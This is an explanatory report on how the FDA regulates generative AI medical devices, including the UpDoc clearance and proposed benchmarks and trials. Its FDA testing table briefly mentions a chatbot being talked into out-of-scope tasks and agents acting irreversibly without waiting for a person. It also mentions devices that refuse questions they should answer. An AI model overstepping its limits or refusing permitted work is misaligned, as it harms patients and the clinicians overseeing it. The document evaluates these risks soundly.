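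But the new tool would cover much more than existing software. Aidoc, a radiology AI company, expects its First Read software to draft reports on more than 100 specified findings, a spokesperson told Healthcare Dive. Companies validate most radiology AI tools on how well they detect or diagnose individual findings, according to *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026). The FDA could reasonably treat drafting a whole report as a new intended use.

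Even if it did not, the technology would probably raise different questions. Sham Sokka, DeepHealth's chief operating and technology officer, told Palmer that makers of detection tools have concentrated on sensitivity, while drafting tools also have to be highly specific. A tool that can report thousands of findings has many chances to report one that isn't there. A draft may also be wrong about where a finding is, how severe it is or whether it has changed since the last image. Amy Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, finds them generally weak at measuring and precisely locating findings, and says they can still hallucinate.

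De Novo therefore seems the most likely route for the first such tool. The special controls might include a defined list of findings, a radiologist's review of every draft, and monitoring after sale. The case for class II would depend heavily on whether that review catches errors. If the FDA shared Nina Kottler's doubt that radiologists can stay alert on every exam and saw no other way to catch the errors, it could require premarket approval.

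A company could try for a 510(k) by limiting the draft to a few findings that cleared software already detects and describing them in fixed sentences. This would make the tool easier to compare with a predicate, but much less useful to a radiologist, who would still have to write the rest of the report.

Later companies could use the first authorized drafting tool as a predicate. Harrison.ai, another radiology AI company, has petitioned the FDA to ease premarket requirements for four existing types of radiology software. Carey reports that vendors that already have a 510(k) for such software could add capabilities by meeting postmarket study requirements instead of submitting another 510(k). The proposal would help with report drafting only if the FDA placed drafting tools in one of the four types.

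### An autonomous prescriber

If a chatbot interviewed a patient, made a diagnosis and prescribed a drug without a clinician, the company would also have to comply with the laws on who may prescribe. An FDA device authorization does not override those laws.

A 510(k) is very unlikely here. A company that used a supervised product as its predicate would have to argue that removing the clinician left the intended use unchanged. The FDA's 2024 briefing suggests otherwise, because it lists both more automation and less clinician oversight as examples of new intended uses. The company would also have to explain who catches a wrong prescription, which is much less of a concern when a clinician supervises the product.

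The choice between De Novo and premarket approval would depend on how much the software could prescribe. The FDA has used both pathways for products that automatically adjust one drug, insulin, according to one kind of measurement. In 2016 it used premarket approval for Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, a pump system that adjusts a patient's background insulin. In 2019 it put Tandem's Control-IQ software in class II through De Novo.

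De Novo might suit software that could prescribe only a standard antibiotic, and only after a positive strep test and an allergy check. The FDA could specify which test the software must rely on, which patients it must refer to a clinician and how often it may make a mistake. It would be much harder to write such controls for software that treats any complaint with any drug. That product would probably need premarket approval, and its maker would need evidence for every use it claimed. Most companies would probably narrow their claims instead.

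### The two-axis risk framework

In its 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggests another way to sort such products, which is to place each generative AI function on a grid. The horizontal axis shows what the function does and how independently, and the vertical axis shows how serious the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output. Risk increases toward the upper right of the grid.

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) names the four levels of activity:

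| Level | What the function does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informational, non-directive | Gives information without pointing to an action | A risk score for a future cardiovascular event |
| Informational, action-directing | Steers the user toward an action | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Action-taking, supervised | Acts under a health care professional's supervision | Starting a set of clinical orders that a clinician oversees |
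| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Acts without that supervision | Prescribing an antibiotic on its own for confirmed strep throat |

The boundary between the two informational levels depends on the substance of the output. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should." According to Crowell & Moring, assigning a diagnosis or prescribing a drug counts as taking action.

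The consequences axis runs from limited to severe, and equally autonomous functions can fall at different points on it. The FDA compares software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat with software that autonomously starts orders for thrombolytic therapy in a stroke patient. Thrombolytic drugs dissolve blood clots and can cause dangerous bleeding, so a mistake could be far worse. Innolitics reports that, among functions that give advice, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy sits low on the grid, while advising someone on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain, or how to adjust long-acting insulin, sits high.

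The FDA is also considering placing functions higher on the consequences axis when users cannot check their output. Crowell & Moring gives laboratory diagnostics, measurement and signal processing as examples. Patients may also be less able than clinicians to judge an answer. For tools that decide whether someone needs more urgent care, the FDA would count both missed cases and false alarms. Hall Render explains that missed cases can delay treatment, while false alarms can cause anxiety, waste resources and reduce trust.

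This adjustment makes the vertical axis harder to interpret, because a user's ability to spot a mistake affects the probability of harm but not its severity. Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, under which manufacturers assess both. On this reading, greater independence means less oversight and therefore a higher probability of harm. The comparison is helpful but inexact, because an autonomous device that rarely makes mistakes could cause less harm than a supervised device that clinicians have stopped checking.

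### How the grid relates to the device classes

The discussion paper does not explain how a device's position on the grid would affect its class or route to market. Covington finds it unclear how the grid maps onto classes I, II and III. It adds that the FDA describes several test methods without indicating how much scrutiny devices in each part of the grid would face.

In its comment, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants the FDA to use them only to manage risk and decide what evidence a company needs. The Chamber argues that factors such as the consequences of an error and the degree of human oversight do not by themselves determine a device's class, whether it has a predicate, or which pathway it must take. It warns against turning the grid into "a de facto new classification system."

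The Chamber is right about the law. If two companies build drafting tools with the same risks, both tools belong in the same place on the grid, but the first company may need De Novo while the second can use a 510(k). IDx-DR would sit toward the autonomous end of the grid, but it is class II. Position on the grid depends on what a function does and how much harm a mistake could cause, whereas the class depends on whether the FDA can manage the risk with controls.

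Still, the grid could influence decisions under existing law. A move from supervised to autonomous action would often raise a different question of safety and effectiveness, which would rule out a 510(k). The FDA could also use a function's position on the grid to decide which special controls to impose or how much clinical evidence to request. Innolitics reads the paper as tying the amount of evidence to that position, and advises companies to justify their device's placement on both axes in their risk documents.

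Companies would then need to know where their products belong, which can be difficult. For example, the report-drafting tool's output could count as information that a radiologist is free to reject, or as a diagnosis that the software assigns under a radiologist's supervision. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for objective criteria and worked examples because without them, manufacturers may describe similar devices differently and reviewers may have no common standard.

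The Chamber also fears that abrupt lines between categories could lead companies to design around them instead of reducing risk, if a small difference in how the FDA characterizes a device led to much heavier requirements. The discussion paper does not draw such lines, and Arnold & Porter describes the grid as implying a gradient of increasing risk. Existing law has sharper boundaries, because a device either has a suitable predicate or it doesn't. The Chamber's concern would become more pressing if the FDA attached fixed requirements to each of the four activity levels.

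The Chamber also objects to treating functions for patients as riskier by default. It contrasts a tool that gives a patient information to discuss at a future visit with one that recommends changing a medication immediately. This distinction is sensible and fits the FDA's interest in consequences, but it does not remove the agency's concern that patients may act on a wrong answer before a qualified person has seen it.

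### What breakthrough designation gives a company

By early December 2026, no company had announced an FDA authorization for a tool that drafts radiology reports from images. At least three had announced a breakthrough designation, which is easy to mistake for an authorization. Under section 515B of the Act, the FDA can grant this designation to a device that may more effectively treat or diagnose a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition.

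A company with Breakthrough Device designation gets more regular communication with the agency, flexible trial design when appropriate, and priority in review, according to Palmer. The designation does not permit the company to sell the device, lower the standard of safety and effectiveness, or determine the pathway. Harrison.ai reports in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that it has obtained 510(k) clearance for two of its four designated products.

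Cognita CXR, which drafts findings from chest X-rays, received the first of the three designations in March 2026. Its developer belongs to Mosaic Clinical Technologies, a Radiology Partners subsidiary where Kottler is chief medical AI officer. In preliminary results from its own tests, Mosaic reports that radiologists using the tool detected up to 16% to 65% more of certain significant findings and worked 18% more efficiently.

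Aidoc (2026) announced its designation for First Read on June 25. The company expects the tool to cover more than 100 findings, but Palmer reports that the designation applies specifically to detecting and describing four life-threatening ones. The FDA doesn't usually explain why it designates a device, so the narrower scope isn't evidence that the agency considers the rest of the tool too risky.

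Harrison.ai followed in November with software that drafts reports from the current image, earlier images and reports, and the patient's clinical history. In a pilot study, showing radiologists the draft reduced reporting time by 49%, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*. In separate internal testing on 14 important findings, the drafts included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. That figure is promising, but it does not measure how many false findings the drafts contained or how often radiologists accepted them.

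Companies cannot sell these tools until the FDA authorizes them, but some radiology practices already use them in research studies approved by ethics boards. Palmer reported that Hartford HealthCare was preparing in June to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units. Louis Blankemeier, Cognita's chief executive, told Palmer that access to the FDA had cut each development cycle from months to weeks.

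Breakthrough designation is a poor predictor of authorization. Harrison.ai says that only 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorization, though the rest include devices that companies are still developing or testing. Neither Mosaic Clinical Technologies nor Harrison.ai names the pathway it plans to use for its drafting tool. Mosaic refers to "clearance," the usual term for a successful 510(k), while Harrison.ai refers to "marketing authorization," which could mean any of the three routes.

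## What did the FDA clear when it cleared UpDoc?

UpDoc, a startup with roots at Stanford Medicine, makes an app that talks with diabetes patients about their insulin. On June 25, 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared its product as the first medical device software to use "patient-facing large language models." The FDA had granted the clearance six months earlier, on December 23, 2025, under 510(k) number K253281, and later published a six-page account of its review.

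### An insulin calculator that holds a conversation

In its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the FDA describes UpDoc as prescription software that gives adults with type 2 diabetes insulin instructions under a treatment plan set by their health care provider. The provider uses a web portal to enter the type of insulin, starting and maximum doses, glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. Patients use a phone app to report their glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin use. They can type in the data, chat, speak or connect a glucose meter.

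The cloud software behind the app has two parts, a Conversation Service (also called the UpDoc Agent) and a Clinical Service. The FDA states that the software computes insulin instructions from the provider's settings, but it does not say what each part does. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, Shrestha (2026), writing for Innolitics, infers from the FDA record and UpDoc's patents that the Conversation Service turns what patients say into structured data and the Clinical Service then applies the provider's rule to that data.

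Suppose a provider's rule is to add two units of insulin when a patient's average fasting glucose is above 130 mg/dL. The patient tells the app each morning's reading, the Clinical Service calculates the average and the new dose, and the Conversation Service tells the patient the result. The wording might vary, but the calculation is deterministic, meaning that the same readings would always produce the same dose.

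The software also limits each adjustment to 20% in either direction unless the provider specifies otherwise. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

### The predicate

UpDoc's predicate was the d-Nav System from Hygieia, which the FDA cleared on February 4, 2019, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry. Like UpDoc, d-Nav calculates the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes, using their glucose readings and a provider's prescription. The FDA found that the two products had the same intended use, users and settings.

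The FDA's comparison table lists only one technological difference, the insulins each product supports. The company's summary, which the FDA (2025) released with the clearance letter, also describes the voice and chat interface as a key difference, because d-Nav patients had to enter data by keypad or connect a meter. UpDoc also added symptom reporting and safety instructions, such as telling a patient with low blood sugar to eat something sweet. The company concluded that none of this raised new issues of safety or effectiveness, and the FDA found the products substantially equivalent 85 days after receiving the application.

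Both products are class II devices, and the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry for UpDoc lists it as a "Calculator, Drug Dose," product code NDC. That code falls under 21 CFR 868.1890, titled "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator." Shrestha notes that the regulation covers calculators based on empirical equations and lacks the detailed special controls found in many newer De Novo regulations. UpDoc therefore entered a category whose rules do not address language models. The FDA could have written rules for them if UpDoc had gone through the De Novo pathway.

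### What evidence supported the clearance

The FDA decision summary has "Not applicable" under both non-clinical performance and clinical studies. The first entry is misleading on its own, because the reviewers discuss usability and software testing under a separate heading. In its own summary, the company lists software, cybersecurity and human factors tests as non-clinical testing, and confirms that it did no clinical testing for the application.

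The human factors studies examined whether people could use the product safely. Participants included patients with varying experience with technology and diabetes management, and clinicians who set up treatment plans. The FDA concluded that participants could perform the critical tasks without errors that would compromise safety or effectiveness, but it did not publish how many there were or their individual results.

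UpDoc submitted the software's requirements, design specifications, risk analysis and test evidence. Because the software recommends insulin doses, the FDA expected documentation for a "major level of concern," the highest category in the 2005 guidance it applied.

UpDoc's founders led a randomized trial at Stanford of a related voice-based system for managing basal (long-acting) insulin. DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) reports that patients using the system reached their optimal dose faster and had better glucose control than patients receiving standard care. UpDoc was reportedly using GPT-4 as one of its models by January 2024, but the trial ended in December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, so it cannot show how well that model works in the product.

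Hygieia's insulin service was also tested in a randomized trial of 181 patients, as Muoio reported in *Hygieia's cloud-based insulin titration app wins 510(k) clearance*. The FDA cites neither trial in its UpDoc decision summary. Both are relevant to whether software can help patients adjust their insulin, but UpDoc did not have to prove that again to get its 510(k) clearance.

### What the public record leaves out about the language model

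The FDA's decision summary does not mention a language model or any other kind of AI. Shrestha points out that the public record also omits the prompts, the model version and the settings that affect how much the model's answers vary. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how UpDoc tested the model, or whether FDA reviewers examined it separately from the rest of the software.

The Conversation Service may still have been tested. On its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page, the FDA warns that public summaries omit most of the information in an application. A full submission often runs to thousands of pages, according to an earlier version of the page, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023). For UpDoc, reviewers refer to "comprehensive testing across anticipated use scenarios", which could include tests of the Conversation Service.

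Those tests would matter even though the model does not calculate the dose. Shrestha argues that the main danger is the model passing wrong facts to software that then applies the rule correctly. For example, the app might record a spoken reading of 115 as 150. If the target range were 80 to 130, this error would make a reading that called for no change count toward a higher dose. The provider's maximum dose and the limit on each adjustment would reduce the harm, and a connected meter would avoid the problem.

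A missed symptom could be more serious. Suppose a patient mentions feeling shaky, a common sign of low blood sugar, while talking about breakfast. UpDoc's safety lock can respond only if the Conversation Service recognizes the remark as a symptom and records it. The published documents don't give an error rate for this step, though it would have been the most useful figure about the language model.

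### Which changes UpDoc can make

The FDA also authorized a PCCP, which lets UpDoc make specified changes without a new 510(k). Reviewers wrote that the plan has six categories but numbered only five, and the company's summary also gives five.

| Category | Examples from the FDA's summary | Limit in the company's summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default values and clinical definitions | The default fasting glucose range, the maximum dose a provider can set, the definition of a symptom | No change to the clinical decision logic |
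| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins, updated dose ranges | Supported insulins and their configuration tables |
| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting, sliding scales | Must stay within the cleared dosing logic |
| User interface | Spanish or Mandarin, a new portal layout, different icons | No change to safety-critical tasks |
| Ways of entering data | Apple HealthKit, a new glucose monitor connection, voice commands | No change to the type or quality of data required |

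Every change must keep the insulin dosing logic deterministic and must not alter the core clinical decision-making. The FDA summary also requires a 100% pass rate on automated software tests, and imported data must exactly match the values a patient would have entered by hand. A sliding scale can be deterministic because it is a table that assigns a fixed dose to each range of glucose readings.

None of the categories covers replacing the language model. UpDoc could use the plan to support Mandarin or add voice commands, and either might require work on the Conversation Service. But the published plan gives no examples of switching models and includes no tests specifically for a new model.

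Replacing the model would not automatically require a new 510(k). Under the rule quoted in the FDA clearance letter, a change requires one if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. UpDoc would make that judgment first, and the company says it will do so for any change outside the plan. It could argue that a new model leaves the dosing rule untouched, but it would also have to consider whether the new model misses more symptoms.

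### Has the FDA authorized a generative AI device?

In September 2026, three months after UpDoc's announcement, Health and Human Services spokesperson Grace Davis Jamison told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized a generative AI-enabled device. By then the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. The article also quotes UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, praising the FDA's discussion paper, but does not address the apparent conflict between Jamison's statement and the company's claim.

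The two statements use different terms, most likely because the FDA does not count every device containing a language model as generative AI-enabled. The FDA's 2024 definition requires generative AI to be integral to the device, meaning that it plays a critical role in the device's primary functions or directly enables its output. UpDoc's primary output is an insulin dose, which the software calculates from the provider's rule. Patients can also enter their data without a conversation. On this reading, UpDoc is a dose calculator that patients can operate through a language model.

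This is an inference, because neither the published clearance documents nor Davis Jamison's reported comments explain how the FDA classifies UpDoc, but it fits how the agency handled the application. If reviewers did not regard UpDoc as a generative device, its clearance is consistent with the FDA staff's 2024 prediction that generative devices would likely be unable to use a non-generative predicate.

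The definition leaves room for disagreement. UpDoc could argue that the model is part of the device's functionality because patients can receive their instructions through the conversation. As quoted by Eglovitch, the August 2026 discussion paper defines generative AI to include models that produce text and audio. UpDoc's claim would be harder to reconcile with the FDA's October 2023 statement that it had authorized no device that "uses generative AI" or "is powered by large language models." That statement did not require the technology to be integral.

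Another possibility is that the version cleared in December did not include a language model. On the day of the announcement, Shrestha thought UpDoc might be referring to a newer 510(k) that added one, despite the word "confirmed" in the article's title. Law firms, including McGuireWoods in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, have since linked the announcement to the December clearance. That suggests there was only one clearance, but it does not show which model, if any, the FDA reviewed.

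The spokesperson, Davis Jamison, could also have overlooked UpDoc. The FDA identifies devices for its public AI list mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their summaries or classifications, and UpDoc's decision summary contains none. The agency has said it will explore ways to tag devices that incorporate language models, and it encourages companies to disclose these models. But Jamison may have relied on better internal records, so this explanation is more speculative.

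UpDoc's claim to be first is also hard to check, because an earlier device could have used a language model without mentioning it in a public summary. McGuireWoods attributes the claim to the company in the body of its alert, and the FDA does not make it in the clearance documents.

### How far other companies can follow

The Nixon Law Group sees the clearance as a possible "regulatory blueprint for clinical AI" that needs no new regulatory process, according to DHInsights. It recommends separating the language model from the software that makes clinical decisions, as UpDoc did. Shrestha thinks this separation is probably why UpDoc could use a 510(k) instead of a De Novo.

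UpDoc obtained clearance without a clinical study, even though too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar and the FDA's discussion paper places advice on adjusting long-acting insulin high on its risk grid. This was possible because a similar calculator was already on the market and a provider set the limits. Other dose calculators could add a conversational interface in the same way. A company with a product for managing asthma or blood pressure would need a suitable predicate for that use or have to consider De Novo.

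The clearance is much weaker support for a product whose language model chooses the treatment. The maker of such a product could not rely on UpDoc's fixed dosing rule to show that its own model makes safe decisions. If the FDA does not regard UpDoc as generative AI-enabled, the case shows how to add a language model to a device without placing it in that category, but not how the agency would review a device that is in it.

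UpDoc's marketing describes more than the FDA cleared. In its June release, UpDoc says its platform can facilitate lab orders and coordinate with care teams, and that clinicians will be able to have AI agents complete tasks "autonomously on their behalf." The cleared indication covers insulin management under a provider's plan. Some of the other tasks may not need FDA clearance, but clearance K253281 is not evidence that the agency reviewed them.

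In September, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research, had selected it to lead development of an "autonomous clinical AI system." The law firm Steptoe expects other developers to move toward autonomy too, by giving the model a little more of the decision in each new product. Each step would make UpDoc's clearance less useful as a precedent, because the FDA would have to evaluate judgments that UpDoc left to a fixed rule and a clinician.

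## How could anyone test a device whose inputs and outputs are open-ended?

UpDoc's insulin rule is easy to test because the same readings always produce the same dose. If a language model makes the medical judgment itself, its maker has no such fixed rule to check. For example, patients can use any words to describe their symptoms to a chatbot that tells them how urgently they need care, and the chatbot can reply in just as many ways.

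### How companies test an ordinary AI device

Suppose a company tests software that looks for lung nodules on 1,000 chest scans that its developers did not use in training, and radiologists label each scan. If 200 scans contain a nodule and the software flags 180 of them, its sensitivity is 90%. If it correctly clears 760 of the other 800, its specificity is 95%. The company can also estimate the uncertainty due to chance. With 200 positive scans, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity is about 85% to 94%.

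The method works because the software has one task and gives one answer per scan, and each scan has one correct label. Even then, a good result may not carry over to another hospital. In a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, Coleman (2026) notes that AI devices often do well in testing but are less reliable on patients whose data differ from the development data.

For the triage chatbot, even collecting a sample is difficult. A patient may leave out the most important symptom or mention it only when asked, and what the patient writes next depends on what the chatbot has just said. The company therefore can't record a conversation once and replay it to every new version, as it could with a scan.

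Labels are also harder to assign. Two doctors may reasonably disagree about whether someone should be seen today or tomorrow, and two replies can give the same advice in different words. A reply can also be partly right, as when it sends the patient to the hospital but names the wrong illness. Someone has to decide which replies are acceptable before anyone can count errors.

The answers also vary. If the company asks the same question ten times and gets nine good answers, neither "pass" nor "fail" describes the result. Small changes in wording can also change the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), volunteers consulted chatbots about invented medical cases. Two volunteers sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to lie down in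 a dark room and the other, correctly, to seek emergency care.

### What a clean test result can prove

Suppose the company overcomes these problems, tests the chatbot on *n* realistic cases, and finds no dangerous answers. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the chatbot fails in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* for which that chance is 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

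With 300 clean cases, the company can rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 clean cases. If one case fails, it needs about 4,700 cases in total, and if two fail, about 6,300. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a chatbot would give 1,000 dangerous answers in a million conversations.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If the company runs 300 cases ten times each, it has 3,000 answers but still only 300 cases. It learns from the repeats how much the answers to each case vary, but very little about cases it did not include.

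The bound also applies only to the mix of cases in the sample. If 30 of the 3,000 test patients are pregnant, the clean result rules out only failure rates above about 10% for them. To get the 1-in-1,000 bound for each of ten patient groups, the company would need about 30,000 cases. Performance can also differ a lot between kinds of question, so a test made up mostly of settled questions could miss poor performance on others. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, was 80% accurate on questions about hypertension guidelines but only 36% accurate where the evidence was weaker.

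Finally, the result applies only to the version tested. If the company rewrites its instructions to the model or switches models, it no longer has a bound for the product it sells. The company can run the same 3,000 cases again, but if its developers have used those cases to fix the chatbot, a clean result will be too optimistic.

### Why the FDA looked to medical licensing

The FDA writes in its discussion paper that it "may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" a generative AI device could encounter, as quoted in DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The same reasoning applies to testing doctors. A medical board samples a doctor's knowledge with an exam, requires a period of supervised practice, and infers from these how the doctor will handle other cases.

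Innolitics lists three papers that the FDA cites for the analogy. In one, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026, Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard propose that a generative AI tool take the same certification exams as a clinician, work under expert supervision as a medical resident does, and be retrained and recertified over time. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, quotes them as calling this "not a regulatory scheme but an oversight mechanism." They suggest that the FDA or a new public-private review board could run it.

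Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more specific plan in *JAMA* in April 2026 for AI systems that would provide care with little or no supervision. Bergman explained to Penn LDI that such a system would have to at least match the median score of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and pass any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well, it would receive a license limited to certain tasks in a certain setting, renewable every year or two. The third paper, by Freyer and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025.

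Eric Bressman and three co-authors had made a similar proposal in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025. According to Penn LDI, they think the FDA's current framework works best for a narrow tool from a single manufacturer. Under their proposal, AI systems would pass "national board examinations" for defined competencies, then complete a supervised "residency" in accredited health systems. Each year, developers would rerun updated benchmarks and report clinical results. The FDA could keep its role before sale, and state medical boards could handle discipline. An accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, calls the proposal "a clever thought experiment" but warns that it would be hard to define who is responsible and to find enough regulatory expertise.

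These papers are proposals, and none of them tests whether licensing would keep patients safe. They also go beyond what the FDA is considering, because a license to practice would be legally different from a device authorization. Bergman's team wants Congress to create a new office to grant the licenses.

The analogy also has a weakness, because a licensing exam is only one of many things a medical board knows about a doctor, who has also spent years treating patients under observation. In *Passing is not entrusting* (2026), a paper on certifying intensive care doctors, Nica, Istrate and Povoa distinguish between producing a correct answer and exercising judgment under professional responsibility. They also question how much medical exams prove about people, since language models now pass many of them.

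Software is easier to test than a doctor in one respect, because a company can run it through thousands of cases overnight, including emergencies a resident might never see. But every copy of the software has the same flaws, so one flaw can affect many more patients than a single doctor's blind spot.

### Benchmarking, the equivalent of the exam

The FDA calls the first part of its competency-based approach benchmarking. WSGR, the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, explains that the agency means well-defined, published and reusable tests that measure performance at a particular time. A company could also write its own tests for its device. The FDA would look at three domains for every device and a fourth for agentic ones. Innolitics reports that the paper divides them into ten elements:

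| Domain | Elements | What a tester might look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies; staying within scope; handling uncertainty | Does the chatbot take too long to send a patient to the hospital? Can a user talk it into a task it shouldn't do? |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge; gathering information; calculation; communication | Does it ask about other symptoms before settling on a diagnosis? Does it adjust a dose for weight? |
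| Generalizability | Consistency; performance across patient groups | Does its advice change when someone rewords the question or has an accent? |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and using tools | Does it notice when a tool has failed? Does it wait for a person before doing something irreversible? |

A device can also fail by being too cautious, whether it sends everyone to the emergency department or refuses questions that it should answer.

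The agency does not expect every element to apply to every device, according to Crowell & Moring. For example, a tool that drafts X-ray reports would not need a test of how it responds to frightened patients. Companies would test the finished product rather than the foundation model alone. WSGR says a device's performance also depends on its prompts, the documents it can search, its guardrails and its user interface, so a high score for the foundation model is unlikely to be enough.

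Innolitics reports that the FDA names three problems with public benchmarks. The first is contamination, when a model may have memorized the answers because the questions were in its training data. The second is saturation, when so many models score near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a 2025 review of 39 benchmarks, reports that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96% on MedQA, a popular set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The third is that the questions may not represent what users will ask. Experts tend to write clear questions that include the relevant facts, and patients often don't.

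A company could avoid contamination by using unpublished questions. The FDA asks whether independent organizations could keep such datasets secure and run parts of the tests. CTA, a trade group for consumer technology companies, told the agency in a letter that no standardized protocols exist for proving that generative AI tools are clinically valid.

### Do benchmark scores predict results with real users?

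Bean and colleagues tested how well people assess medical scenarios with a chatbot's help, in a randomized study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and revised them until they agreed on what the patient should do. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant read up to two scenarios, chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers gave each of three groups a different chatbot, running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

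When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at identifying conditions.

Part of the problem was what people told the chatbots. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only partial information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions.

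The researchers then checked whether simpler tests would have revealed this. They scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated users chose the right action 57.3% of the time, and their results varied much less than real people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users got the action right or none did. Their scores only weakly predicted which actions real users would get right, and did not predict which conditions real users would identify. The FDA is considering simulations and "virtual patient avatars" for automated testing, according to WSGR, and asks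 how companies should account for differences between simulated and real data. These results suggest that a company should compare its simulated patients with real ones before relying on them.

The study's participants were imagining their symptoms, and the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024 using general chatbots, not products built for triage. Newer models are much more capable and may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on medical benchmarks but do not know whether users will benefit. The FDA therefore can't use the study to predict how a current triage device would perform. The study does show that a product could pass a knowledge exam, and even a simulated conversation, without helping the people who use it.

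### Clinical confirmation, the equivalent of supervised practice

The FDA recognizes that benchmarks may miss problems with users, workflows and patient populations, so it is considering a second part, clinical confirmation, in which a company would test the device in real or realistic use. Innolitics lists five methods in order of increasing rigor and patient exposure to the device.

The first is **retrospective evaluation**, in which the company runs the device on inputs from past patients. This would suit the tool that drafts X-ray reports, because hospitals have plenty of old X-rays. It suits the triage chatbot less well, because even if the company used old messages to a nurse hotline, those patients were answering the nurse's questions, not the chatbot's.

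In a **shadow deployment**, the device runs in a real clinical workflow, according to Arnold & Porter, but has no effect on care. Innolitics adds that the company records the outputs but hides them from the people providing care. This tests how the device performs on real inputs, but not whether a busy radiologist would notice its mistakes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA for examples of when shadow testing would be enough to support an application.

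In **standardized patient interactions**, trained actors play patients, as they do in medical school exams. The company can test how the chatbot handles emergencies without putting anyone at risk, and the actors can respond to whatever the chatbot says. But an actor who has studied a case may describe the symptoms more clearly than someone who is ill.

In **clinician adjudication**, doctors review how the device handled real cases, with or without knowing which answers came from the device. The last method is a **prospective study**, possibly a randomized trial, in which the company follows new patients as they or their clinicians use the device. The FDA says it might not require a prospective study in every case.

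Lenz finds these methods reasonable and notes that they have precedents with other kinds of device, but expects difficulty in choosing sample sizes and analyzing the results. The FDA acknowledges that some studies "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints," as quoted by Innolitics, meaning they may have too few patients to show whether people's health improves. It asks the public what the endpoints and sample sizes should be.

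A large trial in Kenya shows why such devices are hard to test. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a language model that checked their notes and made suggestions. Clinical officers provide much of the country's primary care, and those in the trial saw 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits and found that officers with the model were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Their odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

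But the patients did not clearly do better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A regulator who judged the tool by its effect on treatment plans would therefore call it a success, even though the evidence on patients' health was inconclusive.

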